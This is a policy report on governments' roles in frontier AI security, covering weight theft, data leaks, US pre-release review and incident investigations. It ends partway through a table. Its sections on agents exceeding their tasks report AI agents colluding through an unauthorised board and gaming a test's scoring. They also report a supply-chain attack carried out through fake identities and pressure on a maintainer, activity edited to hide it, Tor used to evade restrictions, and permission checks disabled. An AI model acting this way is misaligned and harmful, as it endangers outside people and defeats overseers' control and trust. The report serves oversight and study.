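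A month earlier, Rosen and Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had proposed a more specific programme in *After Mythos*. They called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres and more research on tamper-resistant hardware. They also wanted a small pilot project to find out what it costs to run a model under advanced security, and an extension of the NSA's existing industry partnerships to AI developers. The memorandum offers companies something close to these partnerships, but it includes no such pilot and sets no security standard for private data centres to aim for.

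Funding is also uncertain, because the memorandum's central security tasks depend on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises the same concern about Executive Order 14409 and warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. That risk is real, since RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

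The public record of government testing doesn't provide the missing evidence about weight security. CAISI and UK AISI's joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered jailbreaks and hijacked agents, but not how the companies stored their weights.

### Leaks and unauthorised access

The incidents that became public in 2026 were mostly ordinary lapses, and several happened at Anthropic. In March, a misconfigured content system exposed documents about its unreleased Mythos model. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) reports that the documents warned of new cyber risks. Later that month the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool.

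In the more serious April incident, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that gave access to several models. They could access the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it. Nobody took weights or customer data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

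The intruders had access but had not copied the weights, so Anthropic could end the incident by cutting them off. If they had taken the weights, its fast response would have made little difference.

Anthropic also found that from May 2025 to April 2026 it had given the contractors who rate its models' answers access to models without the classifiers that block biological misuse. About 50,000 people were involved, and only their employers had vetted them. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no concerning misuse. Government vetting might help with the few hundred engineers who can reach the weights, but it seems unlikely to cover a workforce of that size, so companies will have to limit what most of these people can reach.

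OpenAI has also had security problems. A hacker reportedly got into its internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained information about its technology. In 2026, Xint discovered the reasoning-trace flaw.

There is no public evidence that a government prevented or limited the damage in any of these cases. This is weak evidence that governments never do so, because an agency that warned a company about a spy would probably keep the warning secret. But theft protection has no documented successes comparable to the repairs that followed government jailbreak tests. NSPM-11 could change this, although it doesn't require agencies to publish what the partnerships achieve.

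### Models that stay inside the company

A developer's most capable model may be one that no customer can use. Anthropic's August risk report described a "Model 2" that the company had no plans to release. The model scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, which invited outside users could already use (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic was also less sure of its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

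Companies also keep versions of their models that would be especially convenient for a thief, who would not need to remove their refusals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes "helpful-only" models, which have no built-in safeguards and are used by staff for testing, and models trained to deceive or cheat so that researchers can study the behaviour. Other versions have extra training in hacking or biology to show how dangerous a model could become.

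Internal models can miss the checks that come with a release. OpenAI's safety policy requires extra protection during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company releases it. But a small research version may never get the tests that would show it had reached that threshold. Rosen and Covino argue that CAISI should negotiate agreements to test internal models, since its existing agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release.

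Poor records make theft and tampering harder to detect. At Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was neither logging nor monitoring that employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm it. Without logging or monitoring, someone who copied or altered a model without causing visible damage might have gone unnoticed.

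Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked those agents. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it also aims to have central records of all critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. To detect tampering, it has built a prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. These are company projects. The government's influence on such work comes mainly from access, which it has only when a developer agrees.

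### Who bears the cost

Many researchers worry that high security would slow their work, and RAND accepts that SL4 requires much larger sacrifices of convenience and productivity than SL3. Some of its experts said the number of people with access to weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this was neither necessary nor feasible.

Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, about when it thinks powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on matching physical security. The prototypes suggest that the work is difficult but not hopeless, though Anthropic hasn't published the size of the productivity loss.

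RAND thinks restricted interfaces can significantly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. Most researchers need to use a model but don't need to copy it, so companies can give them interfaces that allow experiments but make it hard to extract the weights. Companies could also secure their riskiest internal models first, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends, and hold those to about SL4 while other work continues under lighter rules.

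The harder problem is that a company pays for strong security alone, while much of the benefit goes to others. Companies have a commercial reason to protect such expensive assets, which probably explains much of the progress to SL3. They also aren't short of money, as investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. But they fear losing time, because a developer that accepts slower research may fall behind one that doesn't.

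Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security of about SL4 across the industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but Anthropic will not commit to that unconditionally on its own. It promises to follow its recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Legal security requirements could provide that confidence. So could government inspectors with access to every major developer, who could confirm that rivals had met the same standard without revealing how any of them protects its weights.

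## Have governments helped contain AI agents that exceed their task?

Protecting a model's weights does not stop the model from attacking someone while its developer is running it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their tasks in hacking tests and reached real people or systems. No government is publicly known to have discovered or stopped the companies' incidents. So far, governments have contributed to containment mainly through what UK AISI learned, changed and published after its own failure.

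### How the companies' agents reached real systems

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were working on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each was supposed to work in its own sandbox (an environment sealed off from other systems), but about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheat. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, they got into Hugging Face by combining several weaknesses, including previously unknown software flaws and leaked login details.

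Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause, a misconfiguration that left the tests connected to the internet. After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It published the cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside partner had built the tests, and the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access.

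That first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in a test, but it missed some tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while preparing files for METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, which nobody had noticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

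OpenAI had a similar problem with Irregular, a security company that tests its models. Irregular invented a target for a simulated attack, but the target's name matched a real website. Another misconfiguration connected the test to the internet, and the model broke into the real site. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident the following week.

Testers can prevent incidents like the Anthropic and Irregular one by checking for an open connection before the test starts. Incidents like the Hugging Face one are harder to prevent, because the agents got past barriers that OpenAI had put in place. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

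### The British government's test

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, UK AISI began a routine comparison of two cyber ranges. It ran seven models a total of 122 times. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against malicious hacking. The instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what the agents could do on the open internet.

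AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions that agents took against people or organisations outside the test, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

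One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol obtained an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Agents in separate sandboxes could still affect one another because they could all reach the same public websites.

The attacks failed because the maintainer refused the code and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

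On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but some of the activity dated back to 25 July. The institute had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the test as it ran. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the platform that hosted the project. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

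UK AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and errors in some prompts led agents to conclude that it had no solution within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. The institute also had not told them not to deceive people or misuse the internet connection, because it did not think models with safety training needed such instructions.

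The AI Security Institute also admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had reason to reconsider, because it had published a test in March of whether agents can break out of sandboxes, and had reported on 21 July that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. No agent broke out of the sandbox or tried to in July. The sandbox protected the institute's other systems, but the agents could reach outside systems through the internet connection that the institute had given them.

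### What UK AISI changed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and made three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre:

- Its cyber ranges now have tighter network controls, and staff must justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.
- Monitoring now runs during a test and is meant to flag or block actions outside the agent's task.
- Test designers must assume that a capable model may exceed its task, limit in advance what it could do, and check that the task has a solution within the rules.

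On 1 October, AISI announced that it could resume most of its evaluations, but described the work as only a first phase. It had warned in August that no organisation's defences stay sufficient indefinitely, and that harm can come from agents in internal research as well as from public misuse. Mistakes in setting up tests have also continued, as in the Zero Energy runs, though there is no sign that the error there affected anyone outside the test.

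The changes are sensible because they don't depend on the model behaving well. For the institute's later *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Tests of models from other developers gave similar results.

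These findings weaken a common objection to the incident report. According to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), some critics argued that a model told to hack would naturally hack and should not be called "rogue". But a model that attacks people it can identify as real has a problem beyond unclear instructions. The findings also make monitoring harder, since a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept its false claim that the targets are simulated.

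On 28 September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is probably the clearest case of a public institution adding to what is known about containment, because within two months UK AISI had used what it learned from its own accident to test another developer's new model.

It is harder to say whether models are improving overall. Both Anthropic and UK AISI found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated. If they knew, good results in a simulation are weak evidence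 of how they would act elsewhere.

### Who investigated, and who could demand changes

In each case, the organisation that ran the test, or commissioned it, also decided how to fix it.

| Incident | Who found it | Who investigated it | Who decided on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack; OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible | OpenAI; three outside researchers | OpenAI |
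| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular and OpenAI |
| Anthropic models in a partner's tests | Anthropic | Anthropic, which also prepared transcripts for METR | Anthropic |
| Agents in UK AISI's test | UK AISI | UK AISI; Anthropic separately | UK AISI |

Company disclosure was reasonably fast once it began. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the search began, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. But the four Anthropic break-ins had gone unnoticed until that search. Disclosure also depends on what the company considers worth telling.

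Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that, apart from redactions noted in their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, OpenAI decided which period counted as part of the incident and controlled what the researchers could see. One reader of the report's LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, objected that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent inquiry while setting very restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, and suggested making such access compulsory after severe incidents.

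The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outsiders examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months. Six days is enough to establish much of what agents did, but probably not why training produced agents that would do it. Even limited outside scrutiny can help, though, since Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was preparing files for METR.

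Governments could in principle investigate AI companies without their consent, but UK AISI has no legal power to do so. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico reporting that in September the White House asked the two companies to hold new models back from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Because it can lose access this easily, the institute is poorly placed to demand that a developer change its internal tests.

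Other government actions came after the Hugging Face attack or covered different situations. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The US government's testing framework, completed in August, covers models nearing release rather than experiments inside a company. The largest reported change after the attack was OpenAI's own decision to slow frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards, which Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes.

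Britain may give its public bodies a stronger role. On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover loss-of-control risks, the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and reviews of serious AI incidents. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warning that reporting rules will achieve little unless organisations can see what their agents are doing at the time. Baker's example is an OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, which took months to come to light.

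### Does public testing add danger or set an example?

Critics can fairly argue that UK AISI created a danger that ordinary use of these models would not have. As a trusted partner, the institute had access to configurations of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol that the public could not buy, and it connected them to the internet just after the Hugging Face attack had shown what such agents might do. In about 8% of its runs, the agents acted outside the test's limits. Anthropic found only four break-ins in a far larger set of transcripts, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because UK AISI counted any action outside the limits, not just break-ins, and had opened the connection deliberately.

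The institute also did not tell OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's actions until 3 August, six days after discovering the incident and one day before publishing its report. Developers need earlier notice to check whether the same thing is happening in their own tests.

Ending government testing would remove only a small part of the danger. Companies and their contractors run far more of these tests, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached real systems without any government involvement. Ending government testing would also remove one of the few sources of evidence that developers don't control. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. That suspicion is less plausible when the report comes from a public body that has to admit its own mistakes.

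UK AISI published its account a week after the discovery and, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, released some of the prompts it had used, so outsiders can judge how far the instructions contributed. Others seem to be adjusting too. OpenAI responded to the UK AISI and Irregular incidents by promising to review how it agrees the scope of outside tests, when it allows internet access, and when testers must stop. It also planned to bring national institutes, private evaluators and other developers together to improve shared practices. Anthropic resumed outside cyber testing with a classifier that can block an agent's attempt to leave its sandbox before the action takes effect, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. The classifier resembles UK AISI's live monitoring, but Anthropic may well have built it without UK AISI's example,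 since it had its own incidents to learn from.

On 12 October, the institute tried more deliberately to influence developers with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026). The paper argues that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that dangers now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. It sets out the technical practices and controls that AISI considers most urgent and invites developers to help turn them into best practice, which could later inform formal standards. This shifts attention to the development stage, where the Hugging Face attack began.

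The institute's advice is voluntary, however, so any effect depends on developers choosing to follow it. Its experience with jailbreaks suggests that some will and others won't. Narayan has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out a law on pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Such a law would secure the institute's access to finished models, but it would also need to apply to internal testing to cover agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

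## What has United States review of models before release changed?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the developers with a clear lead in advanced AI. All three are under American jurisdiction, so the US government can delay their models for attackers and defenders everywhere, which probably no other government could do. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to release another to only a few customers at first. Both events came within weeks of an executive order that describes government review as voluntary.

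### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A May draft would have given agencies up to 90 days with a new model, and some in the industry wanted to cut that to 14. The signed version allows up to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

The order's text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a sequence:

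1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold on it.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether a model passes the threshold. If it does, it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
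4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no minimum time between the release to partners and the public release, so the partners' head start over attackers could be a month or a single day.

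The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws, confirms that they are real, and decides which patches are most urgent. Without coordination, several companies running similar models over the same popular software will tend to find the same flaws and swamp its maintainers with duplicate reports. A separate provision calls for CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

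The clearinghouse was due on 2 July and opened about two weeks late, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of defenders in the company's Project Glasswing.

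On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred access to both models for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way.

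The government's letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic worked out that the concern was the bypass Amazon's researchers had found, and objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that applying that standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

US government testers helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Three days after release, another part of the government took the model off the market because of a flaw that outsiders had found. The testers had either missed the flaw or not thought it serious, and in either case their review seems to have resolved little about how secure the model was. But the order was only a week old at launch, and its framework did not yet exist.

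On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk of them reaching people who shouldn't have them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

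### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the federal government had vetted the partners. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch, which followed a day later. Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports Google's announcement on 21 July that it too had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

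The administration finished its written framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. On 4 August, officials previewed it for staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. They do not plan to publish it, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with restricted access for employees and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to the public version as possible.

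Testing a nearly finished product is useful because its safeguards are the ones customers will face, but it leaves out the experimental models and agents inside a company. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, cites a Hugging Face analysis that counted 17,600 hacking actions by two OpenAI models between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI's agents began this attack on Hugging Face the day GPT-5.6 went on general sale, just after the government had finished reviewing the model.

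According to Axios' sources, the framework exempts open-weight models, stating explicitly that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. The exemption may not last, since Mitchell reports that officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open models. Nvidia, a leading American developer of such models, took part in the meetings, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump the week before.

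In practice the exemption matters only for American developers. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that Chinese companies were never going to submit their models, because the framework depends on developers wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. How much the exemption weakens security depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

### Did the delays make anything safer?

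Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after it reached its first partners. A delay can help if the developer uses it to strengthen the model's safeguards, or if defenders use it to fix the software that attackers will target.

The clearest fix to safeguards was the new classifier that blocks the bypass Amazon had found. It probably prevented little harm, because attackers could have switched to other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, that Anthropic's own tests showed could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also doubled its safeguards staff in the month before launch, so it was already taking safeguards seriously before the recall.

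The promises Anthropic made as it worked to return to the market may matter more. For models that advance national security capabilities, it promised to give designated agencies early access to both the models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators. It also promised to tell agencies about significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and provide computing power for government research. These commitments extend nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and Anthropic says some reflect work it was already doing. If it keeps them, though, American testers will routinely see as much as they did in the best cases of 2025.

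No public account links any fix in GPT-5.6 to the extra 13 days. OpenAI took measures against the jailbreaks that UK AISI found before launch, but it might have done so without the extra time.

The June recall order was meant to reduce the danger from hackers, but it was counterproductive for defenders. Project Glasswing's members were using Mythos 5, their strongest tool, to find flaws in important software, and they lost it three days after they got it. They kept Anthropic's other models throughout, so their work did not have to stop. The order affected foreign defenders most. Some American members had Mythos 5 back after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore it to other members, including those abroad.

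The staged release of GPT-5.6 fits the executive order's purpose better. Its first partners had nearly two weeks to search their own systems for flaws before the public could use the model. A well-staffed company can find and fix some of its flaws in that time, but a patch for a widely used program often takes longer to reach everyone who runs it. The clearinghouse could help get patches to users faster, but the government has not published how many flaws the clearinghouse has confirmed or how many patches it has sped up.

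Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has found that AI-assisted attacks have recently increased but exploit no new weaknesses. If that is also true in the United States, getting existing patches to small hospitals and utilities may prevent more attacks than giving large companies two weeks of privileged access.

AI developers were already staging releases before the government became involved. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration had begun dictating which companies could have the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. Government selection could improve security if officials know of an exposed water company that a developer would overlook, but it could weaken security if they favour organisations with good connections in Washington.

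### Gaps in coverage and a new target

According to the Congressional Research Service, a dangerous model could escape a useful review if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to reveal the risk. The criteria are already somewhat narrow, because open-weight models are exempt and the order concentrates on hacking. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless the model was also good at cyberattacks. The framework reportedly refers to "national security risks", which could be broader, but nobody outside the process can tell.

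It is harder to judge whether the review is long enough. It can last "up to 30 days", which could mean only two days. UK AISI's experts have broken a model's safeguards within hours, so 30 days is plenty for finding one jailbreak, but it may not be enough for a full study of what a new model can do, particularly if the developer uses only part of the period.

The review also creates a security risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, agencies may ask participating companies probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results, and attackers may target the federal systems that store this information. Red-teaming results would be especially useful to attackers because they describe attacks that worked. If agencies also hold copies of the weights, attackers could steal those from the agencies too.

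The order makes the government's access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, and the storage rules and access logs that Axios describes would put those requirements into practice. But a review that involves several agencies also gives more people a reason to see the material. Whether the government has reduced the overall risk of theft depends on how it applies these safeguards, and it has not disclosed this.

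### What secrecy prevents outsiders from knowing

Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and foreign hackers could learn which capabilities worry the agency most. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works".

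The administration has hidden most of that as well.

| Part of the system | Who decides | What the public knows |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark and threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Only that the order requires them |
| Which models are covered | Director of the NSA | No list; press reports say open models are excluded |
| Early access for the government | The developer | Some handling rules, from press reports; no full list of participants |
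| Trusted partners | The developer and the government | No list and no criteria |
| Clearinghouse | Treasury, with other agencies | Its name and launch date; no results |

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and later sued for it. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the administration refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

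Officials say the framework is secret to protect national security and because it is still changing. They have already gone through the document with staff from several competing companies, which weakens the national security argument. The secrecy mainly keeps it from researchers, smaller developers and allied governments. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers, who may one day have to follow the rules.

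US allies don't know whether they can be trusted partners. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, August 2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI, which suggests that even close allies have to wait for access.

The public cannot judge how the reviews affect security because it does not know whether any company has refused one, whether the NSA has found a dangerous capability that the developer had missed, or whether a review has changed a model. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI let companies describe flaws the two agencies had found, with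 no obvious harm. The NSA could allow this once a developer has fixed a flaw.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, could check the assessments while the benchmark stays classified. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would take up some of the 30 days, but it would give outsiders a reason to trust results that they can't see.

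### Voluntary review or licensing?

Formally, a developer can refuse a review before release. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, and a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required a licence without authority from Congress, and that the courts would quickly block an attempt.

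The June recall relied on export controls, which already had their own licensing system, rather than on the executive order. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a government licence before it could let any foreigner use its two best models. Lutnick ended the requirement by announcing that "a license is no longer required".

Critics with quite different politics conclude that the United States now has licensing in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued this on the day of OpenAI's limited release. The Center for American Progress bases its argument mainly on the order of events: the government removed Anthropic's models, OpenAI agreed two weeks later to restrict its own, and the administration then told OpenAI when it could launch. The Center infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. But OpenAI described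 the request as part of its ongoing engagement with the government, and it had its own reasons to be careful with a model so good at hacking.

For the leading developers, the critics' description is closer to the truth. A company may legally refuse, but it has little choice when it has just watched a rival lose its main product overnight. Yet the arrangement lacks the features that would make licensing good for security. It has no published standard to tell developers which safeguards to build before they submit a model, and no right of appeal to let them challenge a technical mistake. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, told Mitchell that nobody understands very well what would put a model in the "penalty box".

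Many critics of the process accept that the government needs some power to restrict models. Anthropic, the company that lost most from the recall, wants officials to be able to block unsafe models under a transparent law. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

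Stratfor warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The delays so far have been short, and a real improvement in security would justify them. Uncertainty could do more harm, because a company that can't predict the government's response may postpone a release or move its announcement for reasons unrelated to risk.

The Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic adds to that uncertainty. Early in 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the administration has since defended the designation in federal court. The Center for American Progress presents the designation as punishment for Anthropic's attempt to negotiate its contract for AI services on classified systems.

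This kind of pressure probably makes companies quicker to grant access and slower to volunteer bad news. The repairs of 2025 depended on developers showing government testers their unfinished defences, which is risky if another agency might use the findings against them. Anthropic has not visibly withdrawn its cooperation, and it promised more on 30 June, during its legal fight with the Pentagon. But it made that promise on the day the government lifted the export controls, so the promise is weak evidence of what a company would share if it felt free to refuse. Outside researchers may also hesitate to report problems, because when Amazon's team reported a bypass that turned out to be minor, the government responded by taking the model away from everyone.

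## What do binding laws require, and whom do they reach?

American developers can legally decline a federal review before releasing a model. The European Union, California, New York and South Korea have passed binding laws for developers of advanced models. Only the EU's law holds developers to a standard for theft protection that they do not write themselves. The other three laws apply only to models whose training computation exceeds a threshold, which most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 do not reach.

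### What the four laws demand

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | At least 10^26 operations, plus further criteria |
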